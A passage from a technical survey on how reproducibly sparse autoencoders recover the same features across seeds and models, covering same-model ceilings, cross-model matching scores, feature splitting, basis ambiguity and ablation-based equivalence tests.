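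Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. If each feature had an independent 58% chance of finding no match in each comparison, only about 1.3% of features would go unmatched in all eight ($0.58^8$). In fact, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. Some features must therefore repeatedly go unmatched, while others reappear almost every time. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found a similar split in GPT-2, where features of a 16,384-feature dictionary reappeared with an average probability of about 75%. The share of features found in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are trained, and the curve that best fitted Paulo and Belrose's data levels off above zero.

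The features that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, while those that fired least often tended to have none. The relationship was weaker in between, and many unmatched features fired more often than the typical fully matched one. A score weighted by activation can therefore have a different ceiling from an unweighted score, so the two need separate ceilings.

Some unmatched features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested how well the explanation predicted where the feature fired. Explanations of features found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but some explanations of features found in only one SAE also scored well. For example, one such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature assigned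 to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. If the second SAE had come from another model, a researcher could easily have concluded that the other model had no such feature.

### What raises or lowers the ceiling

Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings:

| Change | Fraction of features shared between seeds |
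|---|---|
| More features in the dictionary | Falls |
| More active features per input (higher $k$) | Falls |
| Longer training | Rises |
| ReLU or gated SAE with an L1 penalty instead of TopK | Rises |
| An early layer or the last layer instead of a middle one | Falls |

Wang and colleagues measured activation correlation instead of cosine similarity and used different SAEs, but found a similar pattern. Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model had a mean MPPC of 0.806. Doubling the dictionary size lowered it to 0.795, and switching to TopK lowered it to 0.726. Doubling the L1 penalty, which leaves fewer features active, raised it to 0.833.

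These effects help explain why some earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, found over 90% of features shared between seeds on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the training loss. They suggest that TopK may make this worse because a small change in the input can abruptly switch one feature off and another on.

The effect of model size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement for Llama 3 8B than for smaller models, but they scaled dictionary size with model width, so its dictionary was also larger. Wang and colleagues measured a higher ceiling for Pythia 2.8B (0.878) than for Pythia 160M (0.806). A ceiling measured on a small model is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling for a larger one.

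The two dictionaries also have to start from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Two dictionaries from such a collection may agree partly because they started from the same directions. SAEs for models of different widths cannot have identical starting weights, so a ceiling measured with same-seed dictionaries would be too high for comparing those models.

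Researchers should also calculate the ceiling and the cross-model score by the same rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the strict shared fraction alongside a looser one, which counts a feature as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine above 0.7 with any counterpart. The looser fraction ignores the sign of the cosine, so opposite directions count as similar. It also excludes features whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less, most of which collapsed during training. Each of these choices can raise the result. Paulo and Belrose's 42% cannot serve as a ceiling for an MPPC, because the 42% is a fraction based on directions and an MPPC is an average of activation correlations.

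### The effect of more training data

Two dictionaries may also disagree because they were trained on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matching each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the percentage of features that met the strict rule from Paulo and Belrose's study. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs.

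| Model and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

Reconstruction hardly changed over the same range. It was scored by how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, with 1 meaning no loss of accuracy. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average 0.007 below the reference, and those trained on 50 million scored 0.002 below. A dictionary can share only 2% of its features with another and still reconstruct activations almost as well, so good reconstruction in both models is no evidence that their dictionaries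 are ready for matching.

Looser matches appeared much earlier. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of features in Gemma's BatchTopK SAE, but the average decoder cosine was 0.45. The shared fraction also depends a lot on the threshold. For Qwen's BatchTopK SAE at 50 million tokens, it was 73% at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

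These figures are not quite same-model ceilings, because the reference SAE had more data. They may also be too favourable, because the SAEs probably started from the same seed. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists from Gemma, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would almost never happen by chance in dictionaries of at least 16,384 features. A shared seed could also explain why the encoder and decoder pairings agree so often at low cosines, since both may reflect what remains of a common starting direction.

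It is also unclear whether the improvement comes only from more data or partly from more training steps. The paper describes the number of steps as fixed, but it also describes using each activation once, in batches of 2,048. That would mean about 2,400 steps for the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens and 244,000 for those trained on 500 million.

#### When two SAEs should agree

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also proves that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if four conditions hold:

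- Both SAEs minimise the same loss over the same kind of activations.
- As the data grow, the loss on the training sample approaches the loss on the whole population of activations.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- Only one dictionary reaches the lowest population loss, apart from reordering, and any clearly different dictionary does measurably worse.

The proof is short. Let $a$ be the largest gap between the sample loss and the population loss, and let $\eta$ be the amount by which training falls short of the best sample loss. The trained SAE's population loss is then at most $2a + \eta$ above the minimum. Suppose that every dictionary differing from the best one by at least $\varepsilon$ has a loss at least $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ above the minimum. Then once

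$$2a + \eta < \Delta(\varepsilon)$$

the trained SAE must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best dictionary. If this is true of both SAEs, they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other.

More data reduces $a$, but it may not reduce $\eta$ if training settles in a poor local optimum, and it does not increase $\Delta$ if very different dictionaries work about equally well. The reconstruction results suggest that $\Delta$ is small for SAEs like these. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were trained on 16 times as much data as the 500-million-token reference and still shared only 42% of their features. The conditions on $\eta$ and $\Delta$ therefore seem the most likely to fail, and more data alone probably won't bring the ceiling to 1.

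### Separating the SAE, the model and the architecture

Wang and colleagues introduced a way to use the ceiling in a cross-model comparison. They matched the features of one Pythia model to three targets, each differing from it in one more respect than the last: a second set of SAEs on the same model, another Pythia model trained with a different seed and data order, and Mamba.

The familiar average of 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba comes from their October 2024 preprint, which used OpenWebText. The version published at ICLR in 2025 used another text collection, SlimPajama, for its main results, and the scores were lower:

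| Target for Pythia's features | New difference | Mean MPPC, preprint | Mean MPPC, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia, new SAEs | SAE seed | 0.81 | 0.806 |
| Second Pythia | Model seed and data order | 0.76 | 0.725 |
| Mamba | Architecture | 0.74 | 0.681 |

The drop from each row to the next estimates the effect of the difference that row adds. In the preprint, the score falls by 0.19 when only the SAEs change, by another 0.05 when the model is retrained, and by another 0.02 when the architecture changes. In the published version, the drops are 0.19, 0.08 and 0.04. The SAEs therefore account for 61% to 73% of the gap between Mamba's score and 1. Using 1 as the baseline would attribute the whole gap to the architecture, although most of it comes from differences between SAEs trained on the same model.

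The architecture's effect is small in both versions, but twice as large in one as in the other. This makes it hard to give a precise figure, even if the comparison was fair.

#### Cancelling out feature complexity

A best-match correlation also depends on how complex the feature is. Two features for an opening bracket will fire on the same tokens at nearly the same strength. Two features for legal argument may respond to the same theme but differ in which passages activate them most, which lowers their correlation. In Wang and colleagues' results, complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, while single-token features matched almost perfectly. A correlation of 0.6 may therefore be good for a complex feature but poor for a single-token feature.

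They checked this by asking GPT-4o to rate each feature's complexity from the ten examples that activated it most strongly. A feature for a single token got a 1, and a feature for high-level structure, such as return statements in computer code, got a 4. Simpler features tended to match better in both the second Pythia and Mamba. The trend was weaker between SAEs on the same Pythia, where the simplest features matched slightly less well than those rated 2. The ratings were rough, though, and accounted for only 29% of the variance in human experts' ratings of 64 features.

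To cancel out complexity, they subtracted each feature's best match in the second Pythia from its best match in Mamba:

$$d_i = \rho_i^{\text{Pythia} \to \text{Mamba}} - \rho_i^{\text{Pythia} \to \text{second Pythia}}$$

Some made-up values show how this works:

| Pythia feature | Best match in second Pythia | Best match in Mamba | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
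| Legal argument | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Lists of ingredients | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.40 |

The features for legal argument and for lists of ingredients both match Mamba poorly. The legal argument feature matches the second Pythia no better, so the architecture is probably not responsible. The ingredients feature matches the second Pythia well, which makes it a better candidate for a real difference.

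In Wang and colleagues' published results, 90% of the differences lay between −0.23 and 0.07, and more than 60% were within 0.05 of zero. These differences are better evidence of similarity than the average of 0.681, because they compare each feature's score with the score it could reach in another transformer.

The subtraction works only if complexity lowers both correlations by about the same amount. A single feature can also look specific to transformers just because the second Pythia's SAE happens to contain an unusually close counterpart. Averaging over several retrained Pythia models would reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues did not identify any feature specific to one architecture, and they warn that complex features can look different even when they follow the same theme.

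The effect of feature complexity cancels out when two averages are subtracted only if both use the same source model. With Mamba as the source and Pythia as the target, the published average rises from 0.68 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, since its first seven layers mostly match Pythia's first three. Subtracting the second Pythia's 0.725 from this 0.74 would make the change of architecture appear to improve the match, because the two averages use different source features.

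#### Did Mamba have an advantage?

Wang and colleagues searched every layer of each target model, so a Pythia feature's match could come from any of 24 dictionaries in Mamba but only 12 of the same size in the second Pythia.

With a million tokens, doubling the number of unrelated features barely changes the best match expected by chance. Related features are more of a concern, because neighbouring layers often contain similar ones. A feature found halfway through Pythia may have plausible counterparts in several of Mamba's middle layers. Each layer has its own SAE, and the search keeps the match from whichever SAE captured the feature best. Mamba offers about twice as many chances for an SAE to capture it well.

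A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Split Mamba's layers into two alternating sets of 12, and suppose that a feature's best match in each set varies independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the variation is normal, the better of the two will be higher than that average by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

If $\sigma$ were 0.05, the gain would be about 0.03. That is more than the gap of 0.02 between Mamba and the second Pythia in the preprint, and well over half of the published gap of 0.04. The actual gain is probably smaller, because the two sets would not be independent. But the extra dictionaries can only help Mamba, so the effect of architecture is probably somewhat larger than the result of the subtraction.

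An easy way to test this is to search only every second layer of Mamba, so that both targets have 12 dictionaries. Another is to train a second set of SAEs on the second Pythia, so that both have 24. Neither requires training another language model.

However, the mix of source features evidently affects these scores more than the number of dictionaries does. Mamba's features match Pythia's better than Pythia's match Mamba's, even though Mamba's features have only half as many candidates to match.

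### Expressing a score relative to its ceiling

A raw score $s$ can be placed on a scale from the chance baseline to the same-model ceiling:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

The result is 0 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a pair of models that match as well as one model matches itself. Wang and colleagues estimated chance by matching Pythia's features to random SAEs with the same size and sparsity as Mamba's. The average almost never exceeded 0.196, so this is a cautious value for the baseline. For Pythia and Mamba,

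$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{0.681 - 0.196}{0.806 - 0.196} \approx 0.80$$

Using the second Pythia's score as the upper reference in the same formula gives (0.681 − 0.196)/(0.725 − 0.196), or about 0.92. Mamba reaches 80% of the agreement possible between SAEs on one model, and 92% of the agreement between two separately trained transformers. The second figure is more relevant to the effect of architecture, but most large models have no public counterpart trained with another seed, so researchers can often measure only the same-model ceiling.

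#### The ceiling moves with the settings

Changing the SAEs or the text can change the raw score and the ceiling together. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results in different settings. The last column divides the Mamba score by the ceiling without correcting for chance, because Wang and colleagues report a chance score only for the main setting.

| Setting | Pythia to Mamba | Same-model ceiling | Ratio |
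|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.806 | 0.84 |
| Half the L1 penalty | 0.673 | 0.800 | 0.84 |
| Double the L1 penalty | 0.720 | 0.833 | 0.86 |
| Double the dictionary size | 0.701 | 0.795 | 0.88 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.726 | 0.89 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.878 | 0.90 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.806 | 0.92 |

TopK gives the lowest raw score in the table, but dividing by the ceiling gives a higher ratio than in the main experiment. By this ratio, the models look slightly more alike, and the raw score drops because the TopK SAEs reproduce their own features less reliably. Without the division, the drop could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

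But the ratios still range from 0.84 to 0.92, so dividing by the ceiling does not remove every effect of the settings. Doubling the dictionary size raised the Mamba score but lowered the ceiling. The ceiling for computer code also matches the main one to three decimal places. This may be a coincidence, but if Wang and colleagues reused the earlier value, the ratio for code is unreliable.

A ceiling is therefore valid only for the settings that produced it. The two SAEs on the same model should have the same dictionary size, sparsity and amount of training data as the SAEs in the cross-model comparison, and the search should cover the same number of layers. Comparing poorly trained SAEs against a ceiling from well-trained ones would make the two models look too different. The reverse would make the models look too similar, and could push the relative score above 1.

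#### Each model has its own ceiling

The formula has room for one ceiling, but a comparison involves two models. SAEs may reproduce their features well on one and badly on the other. Wang and colleagues' comparisons with RWKV, a recurrent language model, suggest how much this might matter:

| Source | To Pythia | To Mamba | To RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.72 (second Pythia) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
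| Mamba | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

RWKV's features match both targets badly, although Mamba's match them well. RWKV may have many unusual features, or its SAEs may be less reproducible. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues mention SAE training as a possible reason for RWKV's lower scores. Training a second set of SAEs on RWKV would help distinguish these explanations. If the second set scored 0.60 against the first, then 0.55 with Mamba would be close to the highest score we could expect. If it scored 0.80, RWKV would look much more distinctive.

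Psychologists have a similar problem when they correlate two unreliable tests. Their usual correction divides the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two tests' reliabilities. Applied to features, with ceilings $c_A$ and $c_B$, it would be

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

Suppose two models score 0.55 against each other and have ceilings of 0.81 and 0.60. Dividing by the first ceiling gives 0.68, dividing by the second gives 0.92, and the correction gives 0.79. This is a reasonable compromise, but the formula assumes that the two measurements have independent errors, and SAEs trained by the same method may make similar mistakes on both models. The formula also wasn't designed for best-match scores, which are each the highest of many correlations. It seems safer to report both ceilings and treat the corrected score as a rough guide.

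One pair of SAEs also gives only one estimate of the ceiling. Training three SAEs per model gives three same-model pairs for each model and nine cross-model pairs, which is enough to check whether the gap between the ceiling and the cross-model score is larger than the variation among pairs. This takes three times as much compute as training one SAE per model, but a small gap is hard to interpret without the extra pairs.

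Researchers can also deal with reproducibility one feature at a time, by first finding the source features that have a good counterpart in a second SAE on the same model, then looking for only those features in the other model. Cornet and colleagues did something similar when they included a second CLIP dictionary in their group comparison. A failure to match is then more informative, because the feature is known to reappear when an SAE is trained on its own model with a different seed. But the result covers only the reproducible part of the dictionary, so researchers should also report the size of that part. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, it would be 42% of the dictionary for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

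A relative score should also be reported with its ceiling. A score of 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.35 and a score of 0.69 with a ceiling of 0.80 both come to about 86%. But in the first case, SAEs trained on the same model barely reproduce each other's features, so the high percentage provides little evidence about what the two models share.

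## Unmatched features that are not missing, and matched features that are not equivalent

Dividing a score by its ceiling corrects an average for unreliable dictionaries, but it does not show which individual matches to trust. Matching can still produce false differences, where a source feature has no counterpart above the threshold even though the target model represents the same thing, and false matches, where two features match closely even though removing them changes their models in different ways.

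### One broad feature and three narrow ones

Two dictionaries can divide the same inputs differently. One may have a single feature for vehicles, while the other has separate features for trains, cars and boats. Researchers call this feature splitting, or merging if they start from the narrow features.

Suppose each of the three narrow features fires on 100 of 10,000 pictures, with no overlap, and the vehicle feature fires on all 300, always at the same strength. The vehicle feature then has a correlation of 0.57 with each narrow feature. At a threshold of 0.7, none of the four features has a match in either direction, so the shared fraction is zero. But the sum of the three narrow features has a correlation of 1 with the vehicle feature.

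For features that rarely fire, the correlation between a broad feature and a narrow one is roughly the square root of the share of the broad feature's inputs that the narrow one covers. It is 0.71 for a half, 0.58 for a third and 0.50 for a quarter. If the broad feature splits evenly in two, each half therefore just passes a threshold of 0.7, but if it splits evenly in three, none of the parts do.

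Dictionaries of equal size can also split features differently. One SAE may split vehicles into several features but have a single feature for dogs, while another splits dogs by breed but has a single feature for vehicles. EleutherAI's blog post *sae seed similarity* describes how splitting can leave two SAEs with different features but similar loss. It also cites a benchmark in which TopK SAEs split features more often than SAEs with an L1 penalty, which is consistent with the lower agreement between TopK SAEs trained from different seeds.

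A related problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may stop firing on "snake" because a snake feature already covers it. If the S feature loses a third of its inputs this way, its correlation with an intact counterpart falls to about 0.82.

A researcher can check for splitting by fitting the source feature's activations as a weighted sum of a few target features on half of the inputs, then measuring the correlation on the other half. Testing on held-out inputs is necessary because, with thousands of candidates, some combination will fit any sample by chance. The check works only when the source feature is broader than the target features. The vehicle feature cannot reproduce the train feature, because it fires equally on cars and boats.

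In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the Gemma SAE shared only 2% of its features with the reference SAE, yet single-feature classifiers recognised a set of chosen concepts about as accurately with either SAE. This is good evidence that two SAEs can cover similar concepts even when few of their features match, at least for concepts common enough to appear in a benchmark.

### The same plane with different axes

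A dictionary can also cover the same directions as another without dividing up the inputs in a comparable way. Suppose dictionary A has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), while dictionary B has the same two axes turned by 45 degrees:

| | B1 = (0.71, 0.71) | B2 = (−0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| A2 = (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Every cosine between a feature in one dictionary and a feature in the other is 0.71 in absolute value. All four features have a match at a threshold of 0.70 and none do at 0.72, even though the two dictionaries span the same plane. They differ only in their choice of axes within that plane, which is called basis ambiguity.

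The cosines can be much lower in larger spaces. Two sets of perpendicular axes in the same four-dimensional space can be rotated so that every cosine between the two sets has an absolute value of 0.5, and in 16 dimensions that value can be 0.25. Two groups of features could therefore span the same 16-dimensional space without any match near 0.7.

The overlap between subspaces is a better measure here. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces of $m$ dimensions, the overlap is

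$$\frac{1}{m}\,\|Q_A^{\mathsf T} Q_B\|_F^2$$

The overlap between two $m$-dimensional subspaces is 1 if they are identical and averages $m/d$ if they are unrelated, where $d$ is the dimension of the whole space. This measure is useful only for groups of features that span a small part of the space. Two whole dictionaries usually span all of it, so their overlap is 1 whatever the features are.

Sparsity often determines which axes an SAE learns. If every input lies along A1 or A2, dictionary A needs only one active feature per input, so it has an advantage over B. If the inputs are spread evenly around the plane, neither set of axes is better, and the random seed may determine which set the SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest that different seeds may approximate nonlinear features with different sets of directions.

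### Stable and unstable features in GPT-2

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, from June 2026, looked for this kind of ambiguity in a real model. It trained 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 features on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. For each feature of one SAE, it computed a reappearance probability, which is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that had a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to the original.

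Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most were far from that average. About 52% were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time.

According to explanations written by a language model, many unstable features activate on fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable features more often activate on whole words, phrases such as "so as to", or broader topics. Among the explanations that predicted activations well, 38.9% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% of those for stable features. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy.

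#### How much unstable features matter

To compare the importance of stable and unstable features, the paper removed random sets of each from the SAE's reconstruction. It removed four unstable features for every stable one, because stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction.

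A typical unstable feature therefore has little effect, so a false difference involving one may not matter much. Some unstable features can be important, though. Delisle and Tan found that few of the 50 most important features in their GPT-2 dictionary reappeared with another seed. Averages over random samples can easily hide a handful of important features.

#### Evidence for common subspaces

Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but they seem to come from similar regions of GPT-2's activation space. The paper took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and measured how much of another SAE's unstable features lay within them. These directions captured nearly as much as the second SAE's own main directions did. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% by chance, so this overlap is stronger evidence when the number of directions is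 small.

A classifier gave similar results. It learned to recognise which features of one SAE never reappeared, using only their directions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, levelled off at about 0.73, and it was almost as accurate on SAEs it was not trained on.

The unstable features have a lower effective rank than the stable ones, at about 60% of the available dimensions compared with 80%. This is weaker evidence because there are about five times as many stable features, and a larger set of directions tends to have a higher effective rank even if the directions are random.

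The paper then gives an artificial example in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, so it contained 1.6 features from the plane on average. SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly with every seed, while the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

Turning axes within the plane probably does not explain all of this. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, two random directions in a plane have a one-in-four chance of matching. If the other dictionary had three random directions in the plane, the chance of at least one matching a given direction would be 58%. Either the SAEs learned very few features in the plane, or they mixed in directions from outside it.

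As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%. We would expect this plateau from basis ambiguity, although the paper does not claim that such ambiguity explains every unstable feature.

Undertraining can also produce false differences. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited compute, reconstruction can seem to have converged while decoder similarity between seeds is within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. It is therefore worth checking that the SAEs have learned any reproducible directions before looking for common subspaces.

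### Similar arrangements in different models

Subspace overlap requires a common activation space, so it cannot directly compare the features of two models. Lan and colleagues instead tested whether matched features are arranged similarly in both models. Their hypothesis, analogous feature universality, is that two dictionaries can have different individual features even though some transformation maps one arrangement to the other.

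The study's main measure, SVCCA, ignores both rotation and stretching of the decoder directions. The study also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distance between every pair of features within each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Rotation leaves these distances unchanged, but stretching does not.

The two Gemma layers that scored 0.70 on SVCCA scored only 0.195 on RSA. This is well above the 0.0004 for random pairs, but it means the distances agree only weakly. The evidence for some linear relation between the arrangements is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a pure rotation.

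Middle layers scored highest, and the first layer of each model showed no significant similarity to any layer of the other. Son and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same two Gemma models and found a similar pattern, with SVCCA scores of up to 0.73.

#### The effect of selecting good pairs

Lan and colleagues' filters removed most of the pairs and raised the scores, but this selection did not predetermine the result. They paired features by their activations and computed the scores from decoder directions, so the selection guaranteed that the remaining features would respond to similar inputs, but not that their directions would be arranged alike.

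Matched features can have a high average correlation but a low SVCCA score. Lan and colleagues mention sets of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. In Son and colleagues' unfiltered results, layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one had the highest average correlation, but layer 39 had unusually low SVCCA scores, averaging 0.374.

Random pairing is a fairly easy baseline to beat, however. Suppose that in both models, calendar features lie in one region and features for computer code in another. Pairing "Monday" with "October" would preserve much more of this arrangement than pairing "Monday" with a semicolon. A matching could therefore beat random pairs because of these broad regions alone.

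Lan and colleagues' tests within single topics are more demanding, because they shuffle features only within a topic. In one pair of Pythia layers, 126 calendar features scored 0.65 when correctly paired and 0.07 when shuffled among themselves. All six topics passed in Pythia and five of six in Gemma, so the similarity also holds within broad topics.

It is still unclear how much the SAEs add. A feature's direction roughly describes how the model's activations change when the feature's pattern is present. If two models arrange their inputs similarly, features that fire on the same inputs should have similarly arranged directions almost automatically. One could check this by replacing each feature's direction with the average activation on the inputs where it fires. If the score barely changed, it would mostly be measuring similarity between whole layers.

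Similar arrangements among the pairs that passed the filters do not show that the whole dictionaries are similar. Reporting the score separately for pairs with high, medium and low correlations would show how far the similarity extends.

#### Converting one model's features for another

Two other studies convert a whole dictionary at once, so they don't need to select features. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a blog post, examined nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations very badly, but a single matrix multiplication fixed this.

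*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used linear maps to convert SAE weights between language models of different sizes. Starting a larger model's SAE from converted weights could halve the compute needed to train it. Converted probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) also worked well on the new model. These results support a linear relation between the models' activation spaces more directly than Lan and colleagues' scores do. But a dictionary can transfer well overall even if some of its features do not, and the paper found that semantic and structural features transferred noticeably differently.

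### Matched features with different effects

Even a perfect activation correlation shows only that two features respond to the same inputs. Suppose two language models each have a feature for French text, with identical activations. In the first model, later layers use this feature to predict French words, while in the second they use other features instead. Removing the feature would change only the first model's predictions.

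Li tested for such failures in November 2026 with SAEs trained from different seeds on the same image encoder. Li removed a feature from the encoder's activations at one layer, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Li then did the same with the feature's match in another SAE, which gave a change of $\delta'$. The output error over a set of images is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

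A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. For example, a pair would barely pass if removing the matched feature changed the output in the right direction but only half as much as it should.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 one-to-one pairs per setting on images that the SAEs had not seen. A match counts as strong in the table if both its encoder and decoder cosines exceed 0.7:

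| Encoder and layer | Dictionary size | All pairs that passed | Strong matches | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

In DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed. Those SAEs averaged 552 active features per image patch, so they were hardly sparse, and fewer matches might fail with better SAEs. No weak match passed in any of the three settings. For removing a feature, the strict cosine rule therefore accepted too many pairs but missed no pairs that worked.

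#### Why a cosine of 0.7 is too low

Li also compared what the two features add to the activations before any later layer runs. This layer error has a simple formula:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two series of activations, and $r$ is the overall strength of the matched feature's activations relative to the original's. For rarely active features, $\rho$ is close to the Pearson correlation.

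The lowest possible error for given values of $c$ and $\rho$ is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. If the directions have a cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the features fire identically. To reduce the error to 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. A correlation of 0.74, the average in Wang and colleagues' original comparison of Pythia and Mamba, would be too low even if the directions were identical.

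Li correctly predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs using a cut-off of 0.25 for the layer error. The prediction took about 0.01 seconds per pair in DINOv2's layer 6, versus 1.08 seconds to run the later layers, so it is useful for screening pairs. However, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a fresh set of images, so features that do nearly the same thing at one layer can still affect the output differently.

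#### Combining several features

Li's experiment also tests for feature splitting. If the second SAE simply splits a source feature into several, the right combination of its features should have the same effect. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each source feature. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 weak matches, of which at most 11 passed with this replacement. Clean splits of one feature into several therefore seem rare in these SAEs.

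Basis ambiguity remains possible because fixed weights cannot always undo a change of axes. In the two-axis example, B1 responds to inputs along both A1 and A2. To replace A1, B1 would have to contribute for inputs along A1 but not for inputs along A2, which no fixed weight allows.

### Substituting a matched feature

Another approach is to replace a feature with its match and see whether the model still works. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) does this across layers of the same model. It matches features by using optimal transport to compare the model's activations on the tokens where each feature is most active.

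They compared it with three other methods. Two use decoder directions, and the third, attribution patching, selects the feature with the greatest estimated influence on the target feature. For 100 features, a language model wrote captions for both members of each pair and judged whether they were similar. Cao and colleagues also substituted matched features into the SAE's reconstruction and measured the language model's prediction loss. The results for layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B were:

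| Matching method | Captions judged similar | Loss after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 58.6% | 2.74784 |
| Attribution patching | 27.2% | 2.74804 |
| Decoder cosine | 20.4% | 2.74774 |
| Decoder distance | 17.2% | 2.74781 |

The share of similar captions varied more than threefold, but the loss varied by only 0.0003. Decoder cosine had the lowest loss, although only a fifth of its pairs had similar captions.

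Captions may be a poor guide to a feature's effect, but the substitution test may also be too insensitive. Most features fire on few tokens, so a bad replacement barely changes a loss averaged over all tokens. The test did detect some poor replacements in GPT-2. When Cao and colleagues matched layers 5 and 11, attribution patching gave a loss of 3.955, compared with 3.800 to 3.810 for the other methods. A more informative test would measure the loss only on tokens where the original feature fires, and compare it with the losses from deleting the feature and from substituting a random one.

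*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also cites an anonymous benchmark, then under review, that evaluates methods for matching SAEs across seeds using both ablation and substitution. These tests are useful because a method that finds the most similar directions or captions may not find the best replacement.

#### Labels that hide differences

Captions can make two features look more alike than they are. Cao and colleagues tested this with sums of two single-digit numbers, such as "5 + 3 =". Plotting a feature's activation for all 100 sums shows which ones it responds to. Two features could both have the caption "addition" even though one might fire whenever the first number is 5 and the other for a different digit. Volunteers compared the plots without knowing which method had produced each match, and they preferred the matches from optimal transport. The other methods often found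 an arithmetic feature that responded to the wrong numbers.

Li found a similar problem with images. A few features responded mainly to one kind of object, so Li could name them from COCO's labels. In 30 of the pairs that failed the output test, both features had names, and in 29 of those the names were the same. The sample is small, but it shows that two features can respond to the same kind of object and still not be interchangeable.

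### Same inputs, same subspace, same effect

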